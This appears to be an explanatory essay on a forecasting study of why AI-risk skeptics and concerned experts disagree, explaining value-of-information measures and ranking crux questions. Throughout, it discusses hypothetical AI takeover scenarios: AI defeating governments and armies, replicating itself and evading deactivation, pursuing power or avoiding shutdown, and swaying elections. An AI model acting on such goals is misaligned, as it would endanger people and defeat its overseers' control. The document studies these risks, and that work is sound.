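Blake's main complaint was that nobody could check any of these arguments. In most research, Blake noted, people can test a theory by observation or with mathematics they trust to capture the problem, but in 2023 they could do neither for AI risk. The concerned group's arguments show that a capable AI could be dangerous without being malicious, but they don't show how likely that is. Gus's 15% and a concerned participant's much higher number both rest largely on judgment.

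Even an AI that tried to kill everyone might fail, since humans are resilient and live in very different places and conditions. Pascal, summarizing the skeptics' case, put the chance of killing everyone with current technology at about 0.1%. The concerned group replied that the AI would not have to kill everyone at once. It could first destroy governments and armies so that nobody could retaliate, and the fate of the survivors would then depend on the AI's goals.

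This reply assumes that one AI, or several working together, can defeat all opposition. Stella thought the best skeptical response was to question that assumption. If AI improves gradually, the world will contain many systems with similar abilities and different interests. An AI that tried to break into military computers might find other AIs defending them because they had a stake in the existing order. Rapid self-improvement would make this protection less likely, since one system could get far ahead of the others.

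### When do the groups expect the danger to come?

FRI asked participants when they would expect to agree that AI had displaced humans as the primary force determining the future. This would require AI to have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never," which suggests they thought it less than 50% likely ever to happen. Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad.

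The 405-year gap between the groups seems odd because both expected powerful AI by 2100, so Rosenberg and colleagues looked through the skeptics' written reasons and held three follow-up calls with them. Besides the obstacles to progress and adoption, the skeptics described futures in which AI is powerful but doesn't take over. It might remain a tool, with effects like those of the internet. It might act independently but under the control of people or other AIs, or it might share human values. Humans and AI might gradually merge, making it hard to say which was in charge. AI might also cause a major collapse from which humanity recovers.

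The same survey covered several ways in which AI could do great harm by 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics (median) | Concerned group (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI unintentionally causes human extinction | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| People's misuse of AI causes a large drop in human well-being | 4% | 2% |

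The groups disagreed most about whether AI would cause extinction without human misuse. The concerned group's median estimate for AI intentionally causing extinction was 600 times the skeptics'. But the skeptics were more pessimistic about misuse that leaves people alive but miserable.

FRI then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10, whether caused by misuse, an accident or an AI with the wrong goals.

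| When one of these outcomes occurs | Skeptics (median) | Concerned group (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to 39.6%, but their total is 30%. The two can differ because the median for each row can come from a different person. If three forecasters split their risk between two periods as 1% and 9%, 9% and 1%, and 9% and 9%, the median is 9% for each period but 10% for the total.

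Over a thousand years, the two groups expected roughly similar levels of risk from AI. The concerned group placed nearly all of it before 2100, perhaps because its members thought people would either lose control of AI this century or learn to manage it. The skeptics spread the risk over a longer period. Their estimate for 2200 to 3023 averages about 2.4% per century, much lower than their estimate for 2100 to 2200.

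When the survey extended the period from 2100 to a thousand years, it also counted a wider cluster of outcomes than existential catastrophe alone. Counting the wider cluster but keeping the 2100 deadline reduces the ratio between the groups' medians from about 170 to less than 5, although the gap grows from about 20 percentage points to 27. The gap falls to 10 points only with the longer period. The disagreement is therefore not only about timing. The skeptics expected the danger later, but they also expected more of it to take forms that humanity survives. The combined figures don't separate extinction from the other outcomes, so they can't show whether the groups would also agree about extinction over a thousand years.

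A public argument in September 2026 also centered on timing, but over much shorter periods. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable," according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, which objects to how readily journalists deferred to people in the industry. LBC reports that Coxon expected AI systems to soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources, and that he saw no sign of progress slowing.

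In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, responded to a television interview in which Coxon had said that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus told readers that they need not worry about that scenario, though he considered many other risks from AI real. In another response, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he disagreed with Coxon "around timing" and thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon. Marcus wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that he had long believed forecasts of imminent AGI were badly wrong.

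According to Talking Points Memo, he also argued that most of the AI insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields it would supposedly come from. That is a fair objection to a confident forecast for 2030, because a biologist can judge better than a programmer whether a pathogen could kill everyone, or how long it would take to make one. Such expertise helps less with a forecast for 2100, which depends partly on technologies nobody has invented yet.

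Marcus and Coxon were arguing about the next few years, but most of the risk that the concerned group forecasts could easily come later. The typical AI expert in the 2022 tournament, for example, placed almost all of the extinction risk after 2030.

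## How can one measure which question would change a forecaster's mind?

If an AI system could assemble the model Ferrari by 2030, Yael's forecast of an existential catastrophe would rise by 3.5 percentage points. Another event might raise it by 30 points but have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. To decide which is the better crux, one has to weigh how much each event would change the forecast against how likely the event is.

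Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures. Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their own forecast. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much one should expect the answer to shrink or widen the disagreement between two people.

### How much one person expects to learn

To explain VOI, Rosenberg and colleagues use an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can replicate itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her forecast to 28% if it did. To be consistent, she must lower her forecast to 15.7% if it does not.

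The average change in Alice's forecast can't measure how much a question would change her mind, because it is always zero. A 35% chance that her forecast rises by 8 points cancels out a 65% chance that it falls by 4.3. The researchers instead calculated how much more accurate Alice should expect to become once she knows the answer to the question.

They measured accuracy with the log score, which is the base-10 logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who was certain and right scores 0, and everyone else gets a negative score. Alice gave a 20% probability to AI causing a catastrophe, so she scores log 0.2, or −0.70, if it does and log 0.8, or −0.10, if it doesn't. Her expected score is the average of the two, weighted by her own probabilities, which is about −0.217.

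Without the minus sign, that number is the entropy of her forecast, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a forecast p, the formula is:

H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero for a forecast of 0% or 100% and highest for a forecast of 50%. Alice's entropy depends on the answer to the question:

| | Chance of this answer | Alice's forecast | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 20% | 0.2173 |
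| Yes | 35% | 28% | 0.2575 |
| No | 65% | 15.7% | 0.1887 |

A yes would leave Alice less certain than she is now, because 28% is closer to an even chance. But a no is more likely, and it would make her more certain. Her average entropy after the answer is 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887 = 0.2128, which is 0.0045 lower than before. This drop is the question's VOI for Alice. In general:

VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))]

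Information theorists call this quantity mutual information. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the formula as computer code and adds a practical rule that a crux must not overlap with the ultimate question. Without that rule, the best crux might be whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2099, which would be almost perfectly informative but unhelpful because it nearly repeats the ultimate question.

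### Percent of maximum

A VOI of 0.0045 means little by itself. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study in which FRI interviewed AI experts to find informative questions, also found the raw number hard to interpret. Both studies therefore compare it with the highest VOI that any question could have. The best possible question is the ultimate question itself, because its answer would remove all of a forecaster's uncertainty. Its VOI is simply the entropy of the current forecast, so:

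percent of maximum = VOI ÷ H(P(U))

For Alice, this comes to 2.08%.

Dividing a question's VOI by the highest possible VOI lets us compare people with very different forecasts. That maximum is 0.244 for someone who puts the risk at 25%, but only 0.0034 for someone who puts it at 0.1%, because the second person expects that even a perfect answer would almost certainly confirm that AI won't cause a catastrophe. Without the division, almost any question would have a VOI near zero for a typical skeptic.

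Even a question about an event that most people would consider important can score low on this scale. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a forecaster who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 25% and sees a one-in-five chance of an event that would cut that forecast to about 6%. If the event didn't happen, the forecast would rise to about 30%. The question of whether it will happen scores only about 5% of the maximum, because the forecaster still wouldn't know after either outcome whether there will be a catastrophe.

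FRI calculates a group's VOI by calculating each person's VOI and taking the median. One can't work it out from the group's median forecasts. For example, a yes on the question about METR and self-replicating AI would make some members of the concerned group more worried and others less. The group's median VOI was 0.0032, even though its median forecast was 25% both at the start and if the answer is yes.

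### Why use logarithms?

Many participants' forecasts were close to zero, and Rosenberg and colleagues think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The log score compares two probabilities by their ratio. If the catastrophe happens, having doubled a forecast raises the score by 0.30 points, whether the change was from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 10% to 20%.

Logarithms alone don't give small changes the importance the researchers wanted, though. VOI also depends on how likely the forecaster is to receive that gain, and a catastrophe with a probability of 0.2% will probably never happen. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the expected gain in log score from a single change of forecast, assuming the new forecast is right. VOI is the average of this divergence over the two possible answers. The divergence is 0.00017 for the change from 0.1% to 0.2% and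 0.00146 for the change from 15% to 18%, so the second change still counts almost nine times as much.

Under the Brier score, a common alternative based on squared errors, it would count 900 times as much. Logarithms remove most of that imbalance. Percent of maximum removes the rest by measuring each change as a share of what that forecaster could possibly learn. The first change is worth 4.9% and the second 0.8%.

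### Why a dramatic but unlikely event can score low

An event that would transform someone's forecast has a small VOI if the person thinks it is extremely unlikely, as McCaslin and colleagues note. Suppose Alice also considers an event that she gives a 0.1% chance and that would raise her forecast from 20% to 90%. Its VOI is about 0.0005, one ninth of the VOI of the question that would raise her forecast by only 8 points. She will almost certainly learn that the event didn't happen, which would lower her forecast by less than a tenth of a point. The event would need a chance of about 0.9% to match the other question's VOI.

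Rosenberg and colleagues call an event like this a red flag, meaning that it would greatly raise a forecast if it happened, however unlikely it is. A green flag is an event that would greatly lower the forecast. In debates about AI, people often call a red flag a "crux". That usage makes sense for someone deciding which warning signs to watch for, but it is a poor guide to what people will learn by 2030.

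An unlikely event can still have a high percent of maximum for someone whose forecast is very low. Kim, a skeptic, put the overall risk at 0.02% and the chance of a yes on the replication question at 0.1%. A yes would raise Kim's forecast to 5%. The question's VOI is only about 0.0001, but this is 12% of Kim's maximum. A quarter of the risk Kim sees lies in futures where the event happens (0.1% × 5% = 0.005%, out of 0.02%). Alice's dramatic event is just as unlikely, but futures where it happens account for less than half a percent of the risk Alice sees.

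A question's value of information (VOI) depends heavily on who estimates the chance of the event. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the skeptics' scores using the skeptics' own changes of forecast but the concerned group's estimates of each event's probability. This raised the skeptics' median VOI for the replication question about 120-fold.

### The forecast participants didn't give

FRI calculated P(U|not C) from each participant's three answers instead of asking for it directly. For Alice, the calculation is (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65, or 15.7%. This method saves time and keeps the forecasts consistent, but an error in any of the three answers also distorts the fourth number. If Alice had given 30% instead of 28% for P(U|C), the question's VOI would have been 0.0070 instead of 0.0045, because VOI grows roughly with the square of the change in her forecast when that change is small.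 Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions, and few people can tell a 28% risk from a 30% risk in that time.

Sometimes a participant's three answers were inconsistent. A skeptic who puts the overall risk at 0.1% cannot also see a 20% chance of an event that would raise it to 1%, because that possibility alone contributes 0.2%. FRI asked people to revise such answers and dropped the six sets of forecasts, out of 647, that remained inconsistent. It dropped another seven because they implied a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% if the event didn't happen, which the researchers took to be a mistake. Four of the 13 dropped sets came from the question that ranked first among the skeptics, which was whether superforecasters will become more worried about AI by 2030.

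*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* suggests asking for both conditional forecasts. Someone who starts at 10% might think through the two cases separately and find that they average out to 13%. The post treats this mismatch as useful because thinking about the question evidently changed the person's mind. But the VOI then mixes what the person learned by reflecting with what they expect to learn from the answer. If both conditional forecasts were 13%, learning the answer wouldn't change this person's forecast, but the formula would still give the question a VOI of 0.002.

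### How much an answer would change a disagreement

Two people can each learn a lot from an answer and end up as far apart as before, so a question with a high VOI won't necessarily settle an argument. For VOD, Rosenberg and colleagues first measure how far apart two forecasts are. They take what the first person would gain in log score by switching to the second person's forecast, if the second person is right. Then they add what the second would gain by switching to the first person's forecast, if the first is right. For forecasts p and q, the total is:

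D(p, q) = (p − q) × (logit p − logit q)

Here logit p is the logarithm of the odds, p ÷ (1 − p). The divergence D is the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log odds, so it is zero only when the two people agree.

The skeptic Blake and the concerned participant Yael gave these forecasts on the replication question. (Yael was then at 22.9%, and the 17.5% in the Ferrari example is a later forecast.)

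| | Blake | Yael | Gap (points) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | | |
| Catastrophe, before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| Catastrophe, if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| Catastrophe, if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart and a no would bring them closer together, so the expected effect depends on how likely each answer is. They disagree about that too, so FRI combines their estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. Blake's 15% corresponds to odds of 0.176 and Yael's 31.5% to odds of 0.460, which gives a geometric mean of 0.285, or a probability of 22.2%.

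Averaging the odds this way guarantees that the combined chances of yes and no add up to 100%. Geometric means of the probabilities would give 21.7% for yes and 76.3% for no, which add up to only 98%.

VOD is the current divergence minus the divergence one should expect after the answer:

VOD = D now − [pooled P(C) × D if yes + (1 − pooled P(C)) × D if no]

For Blake and Yael, the expected divergence after the answer is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466. Their divergence before the answer is 0.493, so VOD is about 0.026. A question that brought them into complete agreement would remove all 0.493, so this one achieves 5.35% of the maximum. FRI calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, and on this question Blake and Yael were the median pair by percent of maximum. The project's headline finding that one of its best questions would close about 5%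 of the gap comes from this pair.

Rosenberg and colleagues also express the result in percentage points, as a gap that shrinks from 22.7 to 21.48. Taking 5.35% off the original gap gives the second figure, but that percentage applies to the divergence, which is not measured in percentage points. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. The gap would shrink by about 1 point, or 4.6%, instead of 1.2 points. This difference is too small to change the conclusion.

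The choice of a pooled probability matters more. If the chance of yes is 31.5%, as Yael estimates, the expected gap after the answer is 22.7 points, the same as now, because Yael's current forecast is already the average of the forecasts Yael might hold afterward, and Blake's hardly moves. If the chance is 15%, as Blake estimates, the expected gap shrinks to 20.9 points. The expected convergence therefore comes entirely from Blake's greater confidence that the answer will be no, the answer that would reassure Yael.

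A question is called a convergent crux if its VOD is positive and a divergent crux if its VOD is negative. A divergent crux can arise when the skeptic's forecast hardly moves and the skeptic thinks reassuring news is less likely than the concerned person does, because pooling their estimates then puts more weight on the answer that widens the gap.

The best convergent cruxes are questions where two people agree on what each answer would mean and disagree only on which answer to expect. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two forecasters, one who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both think a catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. The first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Either answer would bring them close to agreement, and VOD is 99.3% of the maximum. Blake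 and Yael would still be at least 19 points apart whichever answer they got.

### What an event signals and what it causes

FRI asked for the probability of a catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively." Participants could read this in two ways. They could imagine the event happening in a world that was otherwise the same and estimate its effects. Or they could ask what kind of world they would probably be living in if the event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants took the second approach, based on the reasons participants wrote.

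The two readings can give opposite answers. A law restricting AI might make a catastrophe less likely. But if governments had passed such a law by 2030, they might have done so because AI had become alarming, so a forecaster could reasonably be more worried in that world while still supporting the law. Similarly, Xander's forecast would fall to about 25% after a year of 15% economic growth, because Xander thinks growth that fast would mean that AGI, and almost certainly superintelligence, already existed and had not killed everyone that year. This reasoning doesn't assume that growth itself makes AI safer.

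The second reading is the right one for deciding what to believe, because people in 2030 will see the event together with whatever led to it. But it is the wrong one for deciding what to do, because VOI measures only how closely a forecaster associates the event with a catastrophe. A high score doesn't mean that causing or preventing the event would change the risk.

The scores of different events can't be added together, because the events may be signs of the same underlying development. If METR found that AI could replicate itself, other signs of very capable AI would probably appear too, and each would add less information than it would alone. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* points out that one person may see two questions as nearly the same while another sees them as entirely separate. FRI did not ask for forecasts conditional on several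 events at once, so its data don't show how much a combination of answers would change anyone's forecast. Two questions each worth 5% of the maximum could together be worth only 5% if they are redundant, or more than 10% if each answer changes what the other means.

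## Which questions would move each group?

Each group would learn most if people who share its present view changed their minds. Of the questions that resolve by 2030, the most valuable to the concerned group was whether prominent alignment researchers will become much less worried about AI, and the most valuable to the skeptics was whether superforecasters will become much more worried. The other questions on the two groups' lists have less in common, although they overlap more than the published rankings suggest.

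### The top questions

The tables below list each group's top five questions, ranked by median value of information (VOI). The last two columns give percentages of the maximum, where 100% means the answer would settle the ultimate question. Every figure is a group median.

These are the concerned group's top five:

| By 2030, will... | Chance of yes: concerned | Chance of yes: skeptics | Percent of maximum: concerned | Percent of maximum: skeptics |
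|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least three of five named alignment researchers say that their estimate of the risk has halved? | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| two of the US, China, the EU and Russia officially declare war on each other, for at least a year? | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | under 0.01% |
| METR or a similar body conclude that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild? (one-hour forecast) | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
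| METR reach that conclusion? (ten-minute forecast) | 40% | 1% | 1.74% | 0.05% |
| there be a theoretical, in-principle solution to the alignment problem that most people who have thought carefully about it agree should work? | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% |

For a yes, three of the five researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would have to report that their own estimate had halved, whatever it was at first. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, Riley, who put the risk at 30%, had the median score on this question. Riley saw a one-in-five chance of a yes, which would lower the forecast to 15%, while a no would raise it to about 34%.

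The replication question appears twice because FRI asked it first as a ten-minute forecast and then, slightly reworded, as a one-hour forecast. In the one-hour version, testers can reach their conclusion in real conditions or a close simulation, and they decide what counts as effective. Ash, a skeptic, could imagine AI meeting the question's conditions "in an underwhelming way."

War is the only subject on this list that isn't about alignment or dangerous AI behavior. The question counts only officially declared wars, however destructive an undeclared one might be. Participants spent only about ten minutes on the question and FRI did not collect detailed reasons, so it is unclear why the concerned group thought a war would matter so much.

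Both lists leave out the question about 15% growth in world output because it resolves in 2070. It is worth 8.93% of the maximum to the concerned group and 0.02% to the skeptics. For the concerned group, that is far more than any question that resolves by 2030, although the group's members disagree about whether such growth would be good or bad news.

The skeptics' top five are:

| By 2030, will... | Chance of yes: skeptics | Chance of yes: concerned | Percent of maximum: skeptics | Percent of maximum: concerned |
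|---|---|---|---|---|
| the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament put the risk from AI by 2100 at 5% or more? | 5% | 30% | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| a panel of top superforecasters see at least a 90% chance that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 20% | 40% | 0.45% | 0% |
| investigators find that an AI, acting on its own and intentionally, changed or heavily influenced the result of a democratic election? | 0.3% | 2% | 0.03% | 0.09% |
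| developers try to disable or destroy an AI that cost them at least $10 million, after it shows power-seeking behavior? | 5% | 30% | 0.04% | 0.38% |
| an intergovernmental AI safety body exist that includes the US and China and has a budget of at least $20 million? | 15% | 25% | 0.03% | 0.71% |

If the median superforecaster's forecast rose to 5%, thirteen times its 2022 level, the median skeptic would put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 1%. Otherwise, the median skeptic would put it at 0.02%.

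The question about lethal technology also depends on what superforecasters think in 2030, and the technology doesn't have to be AI. Many skeptics doubted extinction because killing everyone is so hard. The median skeptic's forecast would rise to 0.75% if the superforecasters expected someone to develop a technology that could do it.

For the question about disabling an AI, FRI's list of behaviors that count as power-seeking ranges from seizing control of weapons to opening a bank account without being told to. The question could therefore resolve "yes" after either a frightening event or a fairly minor one.

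The international safety body is the only item on the skeptics' list that would make the median skeptic less worried, and the effect would be small. The body must include the US and China, promote standards for AI development, and verify that members follow them. The leaders of alignment organizations must also agree that the people running it understand the existential risk.

### How much do the lists overlap?

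Rosenberg and colleagues report that the groups' top questions do not overlap, apart from the parallel between alignment researchers and superforecasters. This is true when ranking by median VOI, as in the tables above. Ranking by median percent of maximum instead moves the replication question from eighth place to second among the skeptics. That question is in the concerned group's top five on both rankings.

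Percent of maximum seems a better guide to the skeptics' views than raw VOI, because their forecasts are so widely spread. The most skeptical participants nearly always rank in the lower half by raw VOI, so what they would find informative has little effect on the median.

The replication question also ranks second by raw VOI if one recalculates the skeptics' scores using the concerned group's probability for each event. So it is low in the published ranking partly because the skeptics are confident the answer will be no.

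Its second place by percent of maximum is not secure, however, because it depends on the one-hour forecast, which scored 0.90% among the skeptics. The ten-minute version scored only 0.05%. The two versions differed slightly in wording, but the extra time to think may also have affected the scores.

The questions on the skeptics' list about the election, the disabled AI and the safety body are worth more to the concerned group than to the skeptics, by both raw VOI and percent of maximum. The safety body question ranks sixth for the concerned group by percent of maximum among questions that resolve by 2030. Only the two questions on the list about superforecasters' opinions are worth more to the skeptics by percent of maximum. The lists show that the groups have different priorities, but not that the skeptics would ignore news about dangerous AI behavior or that the concerned group would ignore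 news about international cooperation.

### Red flags and green flags

Ranking events only by how far they would move each group's forecast, regardless of how likely they are, gives a different order. The table below lists some of the largest red and green flags. For comparison, the initial median forecasts were 0.1% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned group.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: forecast if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: forecast if it happens |
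|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes two disasters of increasing size | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Testers conclude that AI can replicate and evade deactivation | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI sways an election on its own | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| Major powers go to war | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Alignment has an agreed in-principle solution | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Three of the five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
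| A capable language model never describes violence | 5% | 0.1% | 10% | 8% |
| Governments enforce an international pause in AI research of at least six months | 3% | 0.09% | 5% | 9% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 5% | 0.05% | 12% | 10% |

(For the election, the main text of the study gives slightly higher figures for the skeptics: a 0.4% chance, and a forecast of 1.5% if it happens.)

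The pair of disasters would raise the median skeptic's forecast thirteenfold, but the skeptics thought the pair so unlikely that the question is worth only 0.01% of the maximum to them. In the first disaster, AI must kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. In the second, no more than three years later, it must kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage. Two accidents that killed nobody would therefore count if they did enough damage, although people usually picture mass deaths when they discuss such "warning shots".

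FRI clarified what would count for the one-hour version. AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not count, because similar violence could have happened without AI. A terrorist attack would count if the attacker used advanced AI to build a much more dangerous biological weapon than would otherwise have been possible. Falls in share prices would not count as damage.

The concerned group's answers to this question were unstable. After ten minutes' thought, the group's median forecast if the disasters happened was 37%, which made the disasters one of its biggest red flags. In the one-hour version, the median was 17%, lower than the group's initial median, which made the same disasters a green flag. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that any given forecast of this kind is robust.

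The skeptics reacted more strongly when they had more time. Their median forecast if the disasters happened was 0.32% in the ten-minute version and 1.3% in the one-hour version. On the replication question, it rose from 0.25% to 1%. The study allows this comparison for only these two red flags, so the pattern may be a coincidence. But the skeptics might also have underestimated how much other alarming events would affect them, since they considered nearly all of those for only ten minutes.

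Among green flags, the groups differ most over progress in alignment. Both gave an agreed solution a 5% chance, but it would lower the concerned group's median risk forecast from 25% to 2% and leave the skeptics' at 0.1%. A panel of experts picked by the concerned team would decide whether such a solution exists, so the forecasts may reflect how much participants trust the panel as well as how important they think alignment is.

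Several concerned participants saw the language model that never describes violence as a reason for optimism about human survival. To count, it would have to resist every attempt to trick it while still performing well at a wide range of tasks, and its developers would need "robust theoretical reasoning" to show that it always will. These participants said they were reassured by this last requirement. They cared much less about the model's behavior than about what its developers would have to understand to guarantee it. Ume thought this would take very advanced interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model.

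Slower progress would most reassure the skeptics, many of whom expected the danger to come after 2100. A collapse in investment would halve the median skeptic's forecast. An enforced pause would reduce it by only a tenth, but would lower the concerned group's median from 25% to 9%.

### Questions that would change few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of a question with no value in the data it published from the study. Eve, a skeptic, put the risk at 3% and gave a 15% chance that a question about cyberattacks would resolve yes. A yes required that AI play a part in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks before 2030, and that a security breach kill or injure at least 100 people. Eve's forecast would still be 3% if both happened, so the VOI is zero.

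Six questions had zero value to the median member of both groups, which means that at least half of the people who answered in each group would not change their forecast at all:

- **US growth:** Will the US economy grow by an average of at least 4% a year, after inflation, from 2023 to 2030? (Concerned 25%, skeptics 10%.)
- **Required testing:** Will the US government require testing of AI systems before deployment? (Concerned 80%, skeptics 10%.)
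- **Political division:** Will one party's supporters be at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority for the president and Congress? (Both groups 20%.)
- **Articles and apps:** Will AI alone write at least five review articles in journals with above-average impact, and at least five apps that reach the top ten in Apple's app store? (Concerned 20%, skeptics 5%.)
- **Examples of instrumental convergence:** Will there be at least four peer-reviewed examples, in different fields, of AI models independently pursuing goals such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown? (Concerned 65%, skeptics 14%.)
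- **Opinions on instrumental convergence:** Will at least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complexity researchers agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such goals? (Concerned 50%, skeptics 30%.)

The two groups' forecasts differed most on the question about required testing, by 70 percentage points. Even a very large disagreement about what will happen by 2030 can therefore have nothing to do with why people disagree about 2100. But the question covers any testing requirement, including one that lets a company release a model that fails. A question about whether regulators will block a dangerous model might have scored higher.

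Participants gave two main reasons in their brief notes for the low score of the economic growth question. Many saw no clear link between growth and the risk from AI, and many did not find 4% growth surprising. One pointed out that the US economy had grown faster than that every year from 1997 to 2000. Another thought that if AI did produce the growth, it could be a good sign, because the systems were aligned well enough to be useful, or a bad sign, because they were so capable. A higher threshold would address the complaint that 4% is ordinary, but it would still be unclear which way people should change their forecasts. The concerned group was split on that even for growth of 15%.

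Wording is a more convincing explanation for the low scores of the two questions on instrumental convergence. Both groups considered the idea important to the debate, and related questions about replication and power-seeking scored better. Ume thought four published examples would be too easy to produce. Gus, a skeptic, had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have found one. Wesley, in the concerned group, said the forecast depended so heavily on who judged the examples that it was "essentially meaningless." A laboratory demonstration is also much less alarming than an AI that escapes its developers' control.

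Several tests of AI's abilities also had little or no value. The median skeptic thought it 70% likely that AI will reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030, and would learn nothing about the risk from finding out. The question was worth 0.48% of the maximum to the concerned group. Whether AI will solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as the Collatz conjecture, was worth nothing to the skeptics and 0.29% to the concerned group. The skeptics gave this a 20% chance, twice the concerned group's figure. Most skeptics already expected AI to outperform people at most mental work by 2100, so it makes sense that such achievements would not change their forecasts.

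### How reliable are the rankings?

A question can matter a lot to a few people and still have a low group median. When Rosenberg and colleagues looked at each participant's most valuable question, the median score was 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. The means were higher, at 11% and 16.5%. To illustrate the skeptics' median, they describe someone who puts the risk at 1% and sees a one-in-five chance of an event that would raise that estimate to 3.37%. If the event didn't happen, the estimate would fall to 0.41%.

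Gus shows how much difference this can make. The question about superforecasters is the skeptics' top question because its median score among them is 1.15%, which is Gus's score. But Gus also saw a 3.5% chance of a yes on the replication question, and a yes would raise Gus's forecast from 0.5% to 5%. By the same formula, that question scores about 8.8% of the maximum for Gus, nearly eight times as much.

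These personal bests are probably somewhat inflated. Each is the highest of more than 30 scores, most of them based on ten-minute forecasts, and a mistake that exaggerates a question's value also makes that question more likely to rank highest. Even so, a skeptic and a concerned participant who want to know what would change each other's minds would do better to ask each other than to rely on their groups' lists.

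The lists might also have looked different with other participants. To test this, the researchers used bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew 11 people at random from the 11 in a group, so that some people appeared more than once and others not at all, and ranked the questions again each time. In the concerned group, the question about 15% growth ranked above almost every other question in every draw, and the one about alignment researchers did nearly as well. The order below them was less certain. The question about required testing belonged near the bottom, since in every draw it ranked below even the questions listed beneath it. But the question about lethal technology, which had no value to the median concerned participant, was about as informative as many others in the redrawn groups.

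The skeptics' ranking is less certain. Their top question, about superforecasters, ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the draws. The sixth, on whether the US will adopt at least five of 12 proposed AI policies, ranked above the seventh in only about half. The order of most questions further down was mostly noise.

Bootstrapping shows how much the rankings depend on which people took part, but not whether the same people would answer the same way again. On the two questions that FRI asked in both a short and a long version, their answers often changed.

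## Why does the same evidence weigh differently for the two groups?

An agreed solution to the alignment problem would greatly reassure the concerned group but leave the skeptics' median forecast unchanged. If METR found that AI can replicate itself and evade deactivation, the skeptics' median would rise tenfold and the concerned group's would stay at 25%.

The difference is partly arithmetic, because someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely can't expect to change that view by much. The participants also differed in what they took to be normal, what kind of evidence they accepted and whose judgment they trusted. These explanations are harder to test because the evidence for them is mostly the participants' own comments.

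### Why a low forecast has little room to move

A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later going above 1%, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out. A consistent forecast is the average of the forecasts a person might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the full 0.1% (10% × 1% = 0.1%), so the skeptic would have to drop to zero in every other case.

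The same skeptic can assign at most a 0.5% chance to ever raising their forecast to 20%, the concerned group's final median. The lowest final forecast among the skeptics was one in a million, and someone with that forecast can assign at most a one in 10,000 chance to ever raising it to 1%.

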